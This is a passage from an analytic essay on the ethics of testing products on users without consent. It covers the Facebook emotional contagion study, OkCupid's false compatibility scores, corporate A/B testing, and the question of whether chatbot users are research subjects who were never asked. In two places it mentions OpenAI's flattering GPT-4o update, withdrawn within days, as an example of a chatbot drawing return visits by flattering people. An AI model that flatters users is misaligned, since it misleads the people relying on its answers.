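In July 2014 PNAS published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a formal warning about the study that stopped short of retracting it. In it, editor-in-chief Verma defended the decision to publish. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US policy for protecting people in research. But he was concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

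### The complaints to regulators

EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on 3 July. It accused Facebook of deceiving users by not telling them that it might test their behaviour and by sharing their data with university researchers. Cornell's statement that Hancock and Guillory had no access to users' data contradicts the accusation about sharing. EPIC also accused Facebook of breaking a privacy settlement with the FTC, but Kopytoff (2014) pointed out that the experiment took place before Facebook signed the settlement.

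Senator Mark Warner asked the FTC to investigate too, saying it was unclear whether Facebook had adequately informed users and let them opt in or out. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to PNAS, the FTC and the federal office that oversees research on people, and later to Maryland's attorney general, according to Grimmelmann's list of documents at The Laboratorium (2014). Out-Law News reported that the British data regulator planned to question Facebook and that its Irish counterpart was already waiting for answers. The FTC would not say whether it was investigating.

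Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, apologized for poor communication but not for the experiment. In October, Facebook announced a new policy for reviewing its research.

### What defenders and critics disagreed about

Puschmann and Bozdag (2014, *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*) analysed arguments from a selection of the responses on Grimmelmann's list. They did not try to measure how common each argument was. They found that defenders mostly weighed the study's benefits against its risks, while critics questioned the researchers' right to make that judgement.

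Defenders pointed out that Facebook was already filtering the feed. It selected about 300 items out of an average of 1,500, using an algorithm it was constantly testing, so the experiment replaced one selection with another. Critics answered that most users could not control the filtering and did not know how it worked, or even that it existed. Facebook justified its ordinary filter by saying that people would otherwise miss posts they wanted to see. That reason hardly applied to the experiment, which could hide a friend's good news because it contained a cheerful word.

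Defenders argued that asking for consent first would annoy people and change how they behaved. Grimmelmann replied that if this were a good enough reason not to ask, researchers would never need consent. Hancock himself suggested telling people afterwards and giving them someone to contact. Mary Gray, who studies technology and society, thought Facebook could have emailed participants the results with links to the posts they had missed. Telling people afterwards would have left the experiment's results intact, but it would not have let anyone refuse to take part.

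They also disagreed about risk. Facebook only hid posts, and Kramer described the change as affecting "a small percentage of content" for about 1 in 2,500 users. That description understates the change for some of them. By the paper's own figures, a person at the top of the range lost 90% of positive posts, or about 42% of everything that would otherwise have appeared. Some critics thought that influencing people without revealing the intention is manipulative even if the influence is slight. Several Facebook users replied to Kramer's apology by describing their own depression and their worries about what such experiments might do to them.

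Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists defended the study in the journal *Nature*. They argued that it makes no sense to let Facebook study its users for profit and then penalize it for publishing what it learns. IU McKinney School of Law reported that they feared "vitriolic criticism" would discourage valuable research. *Emotional Contagion*, part of Matthew Salganik's digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that some people think this happened, and that companies kept experimenting but stopped talking about it. The fear was a reasonable argument against punishing publication, and most critics could accept it while still insisting that Facebook should have told its users.

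That same summer, the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some pairs they were 90% compatible when its algorithm rated them a bad match. Its president, Christian Rudder, argued that nobody knows how to build a good website without experimenting. Robert Howell, a critic quoted by Puschmann and Bozdag, replied that OkCupid faced a dilemma. If it believed that its scores helped people find partners, it had knowingly given some customers bad advice, and if it did not, its advertising was false. The dilemma applies less neatly to Facebook, which hid things from users but did not give them false scores. It also would not apply to a company that did not know which of two versions was better.

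Puschmann and Bozdag concluded that the unequal relationship between researchers and users caused more of the conflict than the study's effects did. One of their examples, a Facebook experiment published in 2012, supports this. Facebook researchers randomly blocked some posts from the feeds of a pool of about 250 million users, far more people than the emotion study involved, yet the experiment caused much less controversy. Evidently scale alone did not provoke people, and the subject of emotions and headlines about manipulation probably did.

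### What the public learned

For *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the study. This let them hear from people who would never agree to answer a researcher's questions, including people who did not use Facebook. But the commenters had chosen to write, and all the articles came from American and British outlets, so the comments can't be used to estimate how common any view was among Facebook's users.

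Some commenters were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all. They thought of it as a place to keep up with friends and family, compared themselves to lab rats, and rarely considered whether the research might have benefits. News of any experiment would have upset them, whatever its subject.

Others were most upset about manipulation, and many of them seem not to have known that the News Feed selected posts. One wrote that Facebook was supposed to be "a neutral arbiter". They learned about the everyday algorithm by learning about the week-long experiment, and they objected to both. They also noticed that the experiment affected the friends whose posts disappeared, which the paper did not discuss, and that one of those posts could have been a call for help.

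A third group already despised Facebook and was not surprised. Many of them did not use it, and they blamed its users for being naive. The remaining commenters were also unsurprised but saw no problem, often explaining that software companies run A/B tests all the time. These two groups knew roughly the same facts about Facebook and reached opposite conclusions, so ignorance can't explain all of the disagreement.

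Still, much of the anger came from people discovering how the product worked. In a *Guardian* reader poll that Hallinan and colleagues cite, 61% said the study had surprised them and 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook. Readers who felt strongly were probably the most likely to respond, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thought. But the surprise is consistent with earlier research, which found that many users did not know their feeds were filtered.

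These users understood less than the woman in Appelbaum's interviews, who could describe random assignment and only doubted that it applied to her. They did not know about the test, and some did not know that there was an algorithm to test. Many asked, in the comments and in emails to one of the researchers, whether they had been among the 689,003 users in the study, but they had no way to find out.

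## The view that users are research subjects who were never asked

Many of Facebook's critics thought the company had wronged people simply by doing research on them without asking. Some philosophers now make the same complaint about AI. Joost Mollen develops it in detail in *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025). (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Mollen agrees that developers need to test these systems in real use, partly because the models are too large for anyone to fully predict their behavior. But he thinks the people who run such tests act as researchers without taking on the duties researchers usually have.

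### Four principles

Mollen organizes his argument around four principles from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: researchers should avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and share risks and benefits fairly. Most of his examples are trials inside institutions, such as New York schools trying language models for lesson planning and the US Department of Defense comparing five models. Some of his points therefore apply less well to a company testing on its own customers.

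He defines harm as any wrongful setback to a person's interests, including the violation of a right, so a test can harm someone who suffers no injury. He also sees two practical problems. Researchers working outside a laboratory may not know whom they have harmed, in which case they can't compensate them. They may be unable to fix the faults they find. A manufacturer can redesign a toaster that has a specific fault, but a language model can rarely be repaired so simply, and often the best anyone can do is withdraw it.

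AI companies are better placed than most to trace who was affected by a change and to reverse it quickly. They can record which account got which version, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But these records help only with harms the company looks for, so it can't compensate anyone for the others.

Mollen's standard for doing good is that researchers who put people at risk should at least intend to benefit society and have reason to think they will. He worries that companies now decide much of what anyone learns about AI, and that they may favour questions that help them make money soon. They may also keep the answers to themselves, so that independent researchers can't check them. Whether an A/B test that increases return visits meets Mollen's standard might depend on why people came back.

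His point about autonomy is the most important one for AI users. People who don't know they are in a study can't decide whether to join it or accept its risks. Maria could have cancelled her subscription in March, but she had no reason to because she didn't know about the test. Knowing may not be enough either, if people can't easily avoid the system because their employer or a government office uses it.

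Testing on users also raises concerns about fairness. Testers may prefer places with weak oversight, and they can't give vulnerable people extra protection without knowing who those people are. A chatbot company, for example, may not know which of its users are severely depressed. Mollen also asks how the people who bear the risks will share in the benefits. Paying customers do fairly well because they may eventually get a better product, though so may everyone else, including people who never used the worse version.

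### Why it should not matter who runs the test

In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) explicitly counts A/B tests on online platforms as research. He considers an activity real-world research if the people running it mean to learn something from it under the conditions of ordinary use. He rejects four reasons for holding scientists to stricter standards than companies: how much harm they could do, the conditions they work in, their aims, and their role.

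The third reason is that a scientist wants knowledge and a company wants a better product, but it would be odd to give people less protection because the researcher hopes to profit from them. The law professor Ryan Calo, whom Mollen quotes, complained in 2013 that academics must follow ethical rules even when their experiments are meant to help people, while companies using the same techniques for profit need not.

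Unequal standards also let researchers avoid the stricter ones. If a university team needs consent to collect certain data and a company does not, the company can collect the data and the team can analyse them. Something like this happened when Cornell's board did not review the Facebook study.

People who object to a university's experiment can also complain to the university. When academics secretly tested AI-written posts on a Reddit forum, the moderators filed an ethics complaint with the University of Zurich and asked it to discipline the researchers, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. A chatbot user with a similar complaint would have to take it to the company that ran the test or try to interest a regulator.

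AI companies sometimes ask people for consent before experimenting on them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomized trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers compared how a text chatbot, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice affected loneliness and emotional dependence. They also varied whether people had personal conversations, did impersonal tasks or talked about whatever they liked. They obtained approval from an institutional review board and explicit consent from the participants, who received $100 for completing the study.

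A company could compare two voices in an ordinary A/B test without asking anyone. In the MIT study, researchers outside the company also received people's conversations, which might not happen in an A/B test. That is a good reason to ask permission to share the conversations, but it hardly explains why people should have a say about the voice in the study and not in the A/B test.

Mollen thinks all these cases share a feature he calls "coupling." Before researchers set up an experiment in a street, people can walk there without becoming subjects. Afterwards, they can avoid the experiment only by avoiding the street. How much this matters depends on what they would give up. It is usually easy to take another street, whereas a family living in an experimental "smart home" would have to move out. Someone who occasionally plays with a free chatbot is more like the pedestrian. A programmer who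 relies on an AI assistant to keep up at work has more to lose by leaving, though still much less than the family.

Mollen does not conclude that every tester must get every person's consent. Researchers in a public street may be unable to identify everyone they affect, and he would rather develop new standards than apply old ones that would rule out much useful research. Identifying people is much easier in an A/B test of logged-in users, because the software has to track which account is in which group. The company could show those accounts a message asking for consent, though it may have reasons not to.

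### When everything is an experiment

Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that social media and generative AI companies experiment on people all the time without checks comparable to those in medical research. Bioethicists drew up the medical rules after the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Taylor traces the lack of checks partly to the habit of treating software as a "continual beta", a product that its makers keep improving by watching people use it.

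Her examples include tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and families who live rent-free in return for joining a permanent marketing experiment. She calls generative AI an extreme case, because nobody has to formally consider the possible harms before trying it on the public. She also thinks regulators are wrong to make individuals responsible for using AI safely when they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants regulators to widen their definition of experimentation to include data-driven testing, even when the subjects can't see it.

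But some of the harms Taylor mentions did not come from a test in any ordinary sense. She cites lawyers who filed briefs containing invented cases. They relied on an unreliable product, and they would have had the same trouble even if its maker had had no interest in learning from them.

For decades, people have described new technology as an experiment on society. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued this in an engineering ethics textbook first published in 1983, reasoning that engineers can't fully predict what their work will do. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) argued that researchers were increasingly running tests outside the laboratory and should therefore take more responsibility. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have little experience operating it. By that definition,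 Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of glasses, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design would not be.

Martin and Schinzinger thought such experiments needed informed consent. Since engineers often can't ask everyone affected, they proposed publishing the information a rational person would need and letting a representative group consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel thinks this would be hard to put into practice. If the group has to be unanimous, one member can block a technology that would help many people. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that those who voted no have consented. And with a truly new technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

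Van de Poel therefore proposes sixteen conditions to replace the requirement of consent. AI companies already do some of what he asks, such as introducing changes gradually, monitoring the results and being willing to stop. He also asks that subjects be informed, that they be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. These conditions are looser than individual consent, but a company that tested a new chatbot on its users without telling them would still violate the condition that subjects be informed.

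Critics object that this usage makes the word "experiment" too broad to be meaningful. If every new technology is an experiment, then everyone who bought an early smartphone was a research subject, and calling someone a subject no longer gives us a reason to think that anyone should have asked her permission. Peterson, a longtime opponent of the idea that new technologies are social experiments, criticizes three possible motives for adopting it in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). Mollen summarizes Peterson's view as the claim that the idea is essentially irrelevant.

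This is a fair objection to the broadest claims, and it weakens Taylor's case more than Mollen's. Mollen explicitly sets aside the idea of technology as a social experiment and considers only deliberate attempts to learn. An A/B test is an experiment in the ordinary sense, and industry specialists, including Kohavi and Longbotham, call it one. A research preview is less clear-cut, because the company means to learn from it but may not be comparing anything.

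### How far the comparison with patients goes

Even if AI users are sometimes research subjects, they may not be in the same position as patients in a clinical trial, or make the same mistake. The table compares a typical trial with a research preview and with an A/B test that the company doesn't tell its users about.

| | Clinical trial | Research preview | Silent A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person gets a version | By chance, under a fixed plan | The company offers it and the user switches it on | By chance, through the company's software |
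| Who may benefit | Future patients, perhaps the participant | The company and its customers, perhaps the user | The company and its customers, perhaps the user |
| What the person learns beforehand | The purpose, the risks and the right to leave | That the product is unfinished and the company wants feedback | Usually nothing |
| A likely mistake | Thinking the doctor chose the treatment for her | Thinking the company offered the tool because it suits her | Not knowing that there is a test |
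| Who owes her individual care | Her doctor | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

Random assignment affects a patient in a trial and a user in an A/B test differently, even though it looks like the closest match between the two procedures. The patient gives up a choice that her doctor would otherwise have made for her. Maria gave up no such choice in March, because without the test the company would probably have given everyone the same version. She may have a stronger complaint than the patient about who benefits, because medical researchers usually hope to publish what they learn for the good of other patients, while a company can keep its findings and use them against competitors.

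Whether this is the same mistake depends mostly on what the person believes. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* begins from the fact that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic information disclosed to them. The therapeutic misconception is one such failure.

Users of a research preview can make much the same mistake, because they can misread what the company has told them. Pournaras (2023), in *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI*, suggests that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was itself research, conducted to get feedback from users. He quotes notices from the product, including "Our goal is to get external feedback in order to improve our systems". A user could read that and still assume that OpenAI had decided the chatbot was ready for her purposes. Others may take "preview" to mean early access to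 something nearly finished. Clearer wording might correct both mistakes, as the slideshow about research did for some patients.

A staged rollout can produce the same mistake if the company announces it, as in Maria's case in May.

Users in a silent A/B test are given no explanation to misunderstand. If someone had asked Maria in March, she might have said that the company gives each customer the version it thinks best. She would have been wrong, and her belief would have resembled the parallel misconception, but nobody had given her any reason to doubt it. Like Facebook's users, she was unaware of the experiment because the company failed to tell her. Calling this a misconception would blame her for the company's failure.

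### What a software company owes its users

The comparison with medicine is weakest on the duty of care. Patients in trials expect individual attention because doctors normally owe it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent is central to the legitimacy of a medical intervention, and that its absence can help a patient establish negligence or battery. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, physicians remain responsible for their patients' health even after the patients consent to a study. When van de Poel adapted research codes to technology, he found no direct equivalent of this duty, since there may be no single person in the doctor's position. He asked instead for a clear division of responsibilities among everyone involved.

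A software company promises a product that works more or less as described. Even EPIC, the campaign group that complained about Facebook, treats chatbots as products when it argues that companies should answer for the harm they cause, comparing chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. A manufacturer owes every customer a safe charger, but it doesn't have to work out which charger would be best for each of them. On this view, someone who gets the worse version in an A/B test may have a customer's complaint about quality, but she hasn't lost the individual care that a patient might lose, because nobody promised her that care.

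This is a good reason to treat the parallel misconception less seriously than the therapeutic one, but it weakens Mollen's argument about autonomy much less. A psychologist who recruits strangers for a memory experiment doesn't owe them medical care either, and we still expect her to ask them. People can object to being studied without their knowledge without claiming that the researcher was looking after them.

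The line between a product and a care service is also less clear than it used to be. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and notes that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. These users describe their own circumstances and get answers that address those circumstances, which may encourage them to expect personal care, much as white coats and blood tests do in a clinical trial.

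Companies can reply that they have never offered such care. Pournaras quotes another early ChatGPT notice, which warned that the system was "not intended to give advice". But such a disclaimer becomes less convincing once a company knows that people ask its product for advice and regularly get it. EPIC's model bill would require safeguards against chatbots falsely presenting themselves as able to give qualified medical advice. Those safeguards might correct some users' expectations, but they wouldn't tell users when they are part of a test.

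Chatbot developers also have no settled professional duty to their users. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* describes a patchwork of trade agreements, national regulations, voluntary principles and each developer's terms of use.

When a company changes how its AI responds to half its users, chosen at random, to see which half comes back, and knows that some of them are asking about their health, it has a stronger duty towards them than the maker of a charger has towards its customers. This duty may still fall well short of a doctor's, since relying on someone for advice does not make that person a doctor. People also confide in hairdressers and take health tips from magazines, but a hairdresser doesn't experiment on her clients in this way. The duty should be greatest when the test changes the advice itself.

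If Maria had asked her assistant about chest pain in March, the version that gave shorter answers might have left out a warning sign that the other version included. She would have had no reason to suspect that the answer was short because the company was running an experiment.

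## The views that individual consent is not the answer

If the company had asked Maria's permission in March, she could have refused, but the company couldn't have told her which set of instructions was better for her because it didn't know. Some writers think a company that tests its changes already treats its users better than one that doesn't, and that asking first would spoil the tests. Others doubt that consent forms protect anyone, since few people read them, and would rather have somebody review the company's plans.

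### The risks of not testing

Michelle Meyer, who defended the Facebook study, has argued at length for testing without consent. In a 2015 newspaper article, *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris imagine a chief executive whose employees are missing out on money the company would add to their retirement savings. The executive suspects they would save more if told how many people their age were saving the maximum.

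She could put this in a letter to everyone. If savings went up, the letter might have worked, or the economy might have improved. If they went down, they might have fallen further without the letter. To find out, she would have to send the new letter to a randomly chosen group and the old one to the rest. Meyer and Chabris think people object to this second plan and ignore the same risks in the first, where every employee gets an untested letter and nobody asks for their consent either. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls this reaction the "A/B illusion" and considers it a moral mistake. (Later experiments on experiment aversion have checked whether people really react this way.)

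Companies that don't test an idea usually rely on somebody's hunch. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, describes how Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer, wanted to recommend products based on what shoppers already had in their carts. A senior marketing executive thought this would distract people from paying and forbade him to continue. Linden tested it anyway, and the feature did so well that leaving it out was costing Amazon a noticeable amount of money.

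Only profits were at stake at Amazon, but Meyer thinks the argument also holds where users could get hurt. Facebook's algorithm was already choosing which posts people saw, and she thinks the company would have been harder to defend if it had ignored the conflicting evidence about how those posts affected them. The same argument applies to chatbots. Maria's company had to choose some length for its answers, and it may have had no more evidence for the long ones in February than for the short ones in March.

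But this only shows that tests and untested launches deserve the same treatment, which might mean asking for consent more often. Guy Keulemans' *Product transparency, Corporate experiments* (2015), a blog reply to Meyer and Chabris, argues that untested launches can't justify silent tests, and that the tests instead expose a lack of consent and disclosure in ordinary launches. Hardly anyone expects a company to consult them about the colour of a button, but it is much less obvious that a company may change how a chatbot replies to suicidal people without telling anyone, whether the change affects half of them or all of them.

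### What asking would do to the results

Another objection is that companies run too many experiments for users to read a consent form for each one. According to Meyer, Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was in about fifteen on any given day. Kohavi et al. put Microsoft's current total at 100,000 A/B tests a year.

Asking for consent can also make the results misleading, because volunteers may differ from other users. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users volunteer for tests, and many of them are programmers. Among the volunteers, 70% prefer short answers, compared with only 40% of other users. A test on volunteers would favour short answers by a wide margin, although only 46% of all users prefer them (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%).

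Even with a representative group, people may behave differently once they know what the researchers are comparing. Employees who learned that the company had randomly sent them one of two letters, and why, might save more or less as a result. Someone who knew that Facebook was hiding cheerful posts to see if she became gloomier might have started watching her own mood.

These are good reasons not to explain each test in advance, but they don't justify hiding that tests take place. Meyer herself suggests that companies could ask people to accept separate terms of service for research. The terms would explain that users may see different versions of a page and that the company compares their behavior, and a short quiz would check that users understood. She admits that people may have no real choice if every major company requires them to accept such terms. If joining is optional, the problem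 of unrepresentative volunteers returns, though a company could test a change on volunteers before extending it to others.

People who build software seem open to this kind of compromise. In *Notifying and Involving Users in Experimentation*, Yaman, Fagerholm and colleagues surveyed 130 employees of four software companies operating in Finland in 2016 and 2017. Respondents tended to reject the statement that users don't need to know they are in an experiment, but they tended to accept withholding some of the details. They tended to oppose deceiving users, even if the results depended on it, and were undecided about whether companies should "always" notify users. Only 17% of the people invited answered, so their views may not be typical even within the four companies.

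### Releasing models gradually

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument about whole models in a February 2023 essay on planning for artificial general intelligence. He argued that increasingly capable systems should be released gradually, to give people, institutions and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it. The company could also learn from each release and correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low.

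If a company is going to release a model anyway, it makes sense to find the faults before the model becomes more powerful or more widely used. But companies have commercial reasons to release early, and calling a release gradual doesn't show that the model was ready. The argument also gives little support to secrecy, because people can't adapt to a change they don't know about and governments can't learn from results a company keeps to itself. The public can learn from a research preview along with the company, but not from a silent A/B test.

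### When a test does not serve the user

Meyer thinks a company may test without consent when three conditions hold. The test adds no more than minimal risk beyond what customers already face. It examines how a product or practice affects the people who use it, so that those who bear the risk can also benefit. Getting fully informed consent would be impractical or would ruin the results.

She also says that random assignment normally becomes unfair when there is already good evidence that one version is significantly worse for the people who get it. Medical researchers have a similar requirement, called equipoise, that experts as a group must be uncertain which treatment is better. If Maria's company had already seen that shorter answers left out medical warnings, it could not have defended the March test by saying it was only trying to find out.

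A company can also be honestly uncertain about a question whose answer is of no use to its customers. Meyer's example is Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars and wanted to know if gamblers would notice a worse slot machine. He put out two groups of machines that differed only in how much of the players' money they kept, 5% in one group and 7% in the other. He had calculated that a player would need about forty hours to be confident of the difference. People played both groups equally often, so the casino took 40% more from the second (7 ÷ 5 = 1.4). Caesars then set all its machines to 7%. Meyer reports that a decade later this had led to over $300 million in profit.

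The experiment answered Loveman's question at the customers' expense. Meyer replies that if it is acceptable for a casino to keep 7%, it doesn't become wrong because the casino learned from an experiment that customers would put up with it. The American Marketing Association's *Are A/B Tests Ethical* reports that she sees the limits of A/B testing as much like those of business ethics in general. Her position is consistent, but it means some ordinary product tests fail her own condition that the people who bear the risks should be able to benefit.

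AI companies often can't tell which kind of test they are running. Meyer considers time spent on Facebook a reasonably good, if imperfect, sign that people enjoy it. But people might return to a chatbot because the last answer helped them, because it was wrong and they had to ask again, or because it flattered them, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A company that measures only return visits would count all three as success.

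Meyer's defence of OkCupid has a different weakness. The dating site knew what compatibility scores its algorithm had calculated, and it gave some pairs false ones. Meyer argues that OkCupid gave nobody information it knew to be false, because it did not yet know whether the algorithm worked. The experiment did find that telling people they were compatible predicted how many messages they exchanged slightly better than the algorithm's real score did. But OkCupid could have tested an unproven score without lying about what the score was.

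It also matters what a company would have done without the test. Meyer compares a test with giving the same change to everyone, but easy testing lets companies try many ideas they would never have launched on instinct. Suppose a company without A/B tests launches 100 changes a year, and two-thirds of them bring no improvement, roughly the share that Kohavi and Longbotham report for ideas tested at Microsoft. Every user is stuck with about 67 useless or harmful changes. With A/B tests, the company tries 1,000 ideas, each on 5% of its users for two weeks. Half of the users in each test get the changed version. The average user gets 25 changed versions, about 17 of which bring no improvement, but each lasts only two weeks.

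On these invented numbers, most users are still much better off with testing. But the 1,000 ideas may include a few that no cautious manager would have approved, and it would help if someone reviewed those before they were tested on users.

### Reviewing everyday practice

In *Untangling research and practice*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2016) argues that researchers who wrote about the Facebook study focused on the lack of a review board and informed consent, and mostly missed what had upset people. In her view, people were upset about Facebook's underlying practices as well as the study, and a growing discomfort with "big data" fuelled their anger. She therefore wants an approach to ethics that treats corporate practice and research alike. The comments that Hallinan and colleagues collected partly support her, since many commenters objected to the News Feed algorithm as well as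 the experiment.

Like Meyer, boyd thinks it is a mistake to single out experiments. But Meyer wants people to be less suspicious of tests, while boyd wants a company's everyday decisions to meet the same ethical standards as its experiments. For AI users, boyd's approach has a clear advantage, because if only tests needed approval, a company could avoid review by giving an untested change to everyone, which would put more people at risk.

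A company that makes thousands of changes a year can't hold a meeting about each one. Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, suggested a way to deal with this problem before the Facebook study became public. He worried that companies know far more about their customers than customers know about them, and that companies control the setting in which the two meet. A company could work out, for instance, when someone trying to avoid junk food is most likely to give in, and advertise to her then.

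Calo proposed that the government or the industry commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, much as the US government did for medical and behavioural research in the 1970s. Each large company would then set up a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering, with fixed rules to follow. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers and examine the rest more closely. His example of a project to flag was a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

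He didn't want companies to copy university boards, because companies have to move fast and keep trade secrets. He expected many attempts to game the system but thought that requiring companies to think through their research systematically would help. In Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, he argued that Facebook would have fared better with such a board, because the company would have had set criteria and a record of when and why the board approved the study. That would have made Facebook's decision easier to examine, though users would still not have known about the experiment.

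### Facebook's five reviewers

After the outcry, Facebook built something close to what Calo had described. *Evolving the IRB*, by Jackman and Kanerva, describes the process from inside the company. As Meyer summarizes it, Facebook trains staff across the company and has checkpoints where they can flag difficult projects. Flagged projects go to a standing group of five employees with expertise in Facebook's areas of research and in law, ethics, policy and communications.

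The reviewers weigh a study's benefits for society, Facebook's community and the company against its possible harms, especially when the study involves vulnerable people or sensitive topics. They check whether the researchers have done all they can to reduce those harms and protect people's information, and whether the research matches what people expect. Facebook sometimes consults outsiders. For example, before studying trends among its LGBT users, it asked prominent groups representing LGBT people whether the research would be valuable and what data to collect and report.

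Reviewers who asked the question about expectations might have flagged the emotion study, but only if they had known what users expected. Meyer points out that it may never have occurred to some Facebook employees that people thought the News Feed showed them everything. She recommends bringing in ethicists and ordinary users, who are more likely to notice such gaps and may feel freer to speak up. AI companies may have the same blind spot. An engineer who changes system prompts every week may think it's obvious that a chatbot's instructions vary, and not realize that someone like Maria doesn't know it has any.

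### Fifteen questions about a test

In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) offer a more detailed guide to what reviewers should look for. They start from the same four principles as Mollen, but they expect companies to keep running A/B tests and want them to fill in an "A/B Test Card" for each one. The card's fifteen questions include what the company hopes to learn, whether it could learn it more safely, how it will protect vulnerable people and when it will stop the test. They also propose "ethics-based guardrail metrics", which track signs of harm during the test. In a test of a social media feed, these might include toxic comments or users' negative moods.

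Polonioli and colleagues still generally prefer that companies ask for explicit consent, perhaps in the way websites ask about cookies. A company could skip this only if asking is impracticable and the risk is minimal, and it should then either let people opt out of experiments at any time or tell them afterwards.

They also distinguish visible changes, such as a new button, from changes to algorithms, which users can hardly detect. They want informed consent to be a priority for hidden changes. This would cover much AI testing, because users can't see when a model or system prompt changes. Maria's company could have relied on their work to defend its silence in March only if it could show that asking her was impracticable and that shorter answers carried almost no risk.

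Their advice on vulnerable people is harder to follow. They want companies to screen these people out of tests, as medical researchers often do. But if a chatbot company excluded everyone who seemed depressed, the test couldn't show how the new version affected depressed people, and they would get it anyway at launch. The exclusion would protect them only if the company also kept the new version from them until it had other evidence that the version was safe.

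### Who the reviewers answer to

The obvious weakness of a company's internal review board is that the company pays its members. Polonioli and colleagues report that Facebook's own reviewers had approved the emotion study, and cite a critic who compared this to leaving a fox to guard the henhouse. Meyer, who supports internal boards, acknowledges that their decisions are "almost always advisory only". A legal or business objection from the managers on a board will often end a project, but otherwise the company's leadership decides. A board is therefore most useful when an unethical test would also be bad for business, and it would have had little power to stop Loveman's slot machines.

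Employing outsiders doesn't fully solve the problem. Meyer notes that the more a company pays its outside reviewers, the more they have to lose by speaking out. Polonioli and colleagues recommend boards that mix employees and outsiders, but they would let the employees unanimously approve a test on their own if the outsiders take too long or don't cooperate. That exception could defeat the purpose of including outsiders, since a company in a hurry may be tempted to claim they are too slow. Their suggestion that companies publish the board's reasoning, or at least release it on request, seems more promising, because people who don't work for the company could then judge the board's decisions.

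There is little evidence about how AI companies review their research on people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They report that the lack of formal ethics review in industry and non-profit organizations makes it harder to do research on people there, particularly when the research is risky. This finding comes from three interviews, only one with someone in industry, so it can't show how common the problem is. In the survey, researchers rated complying with ethics rules as a small obstacle on average, about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.6 for lack of time.

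Some interviewees wanted more large experiments, because governments have so little evidence about what AI does to people. One academic thought companies doing risky research should behave more like universities and not rely on "just internal A-B testing". A manager at a non-profit research organization dealt with its lack of a review board by funding student fellowships at universities, which have review boards.

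A company that wants to know how people react to a new chatbot can run an A/B test and call it product improvement. The lack of review may therefore discourage careful studies that ask people to take part, like the one by OpenAI and MIT, more than it discourages tests that never ask.

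## Whether the rules for research on people apply

American rules for research on people apply mainly to work that the federal government funds or regulates, and only if the work is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A company that calls its A/B test product improvement is relying on the second condition. Because of these limits, a chatbot company can often run the same experiment as a university without the same duties. European law requires consent for some real-world tests of AI, but few chatbot users will ever be in one.

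### Nuremberg and Belmont

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trials of doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first rule is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Under the Code, people must be free to choose whether to take part, without force, fraud or deceit, and researchers must first tell them the experiment's nature, duration and purpose.

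Taken literally, this rule would have forbidden the test on Maria in March, since nobody asked for her consent. But the Code is about medical experiments, and its drafters were judging atrocities, so it is a poor guide to whether a software company may shorten its answers.

In 1979, a national commission published *The Belmont Report*, which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. To help determine which activities need review, the commission also distinguished practice from research. It defined practice as an intervention designed solely to help an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as an activity that tests a hypothesis to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It wanted any activity with an element of research to undergo review.

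By this definition, a new product is not research merely because it is untested, so the label "research preview" does not determine whether it is research. But the commission thought that radically new procedures should become the subject of formal research early on, to find out whether they are safe and effective. This partly supports Meyer's view that launching an untested change can be worse than testing it.

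An A/B test fits neither definition well. Maria's company did not shorten her answers for her sake, so the test was not practice. If the company only wanted to improve its own product, the test may not have been research either. The commission knew its categories came from medicine and behavioral science. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor.

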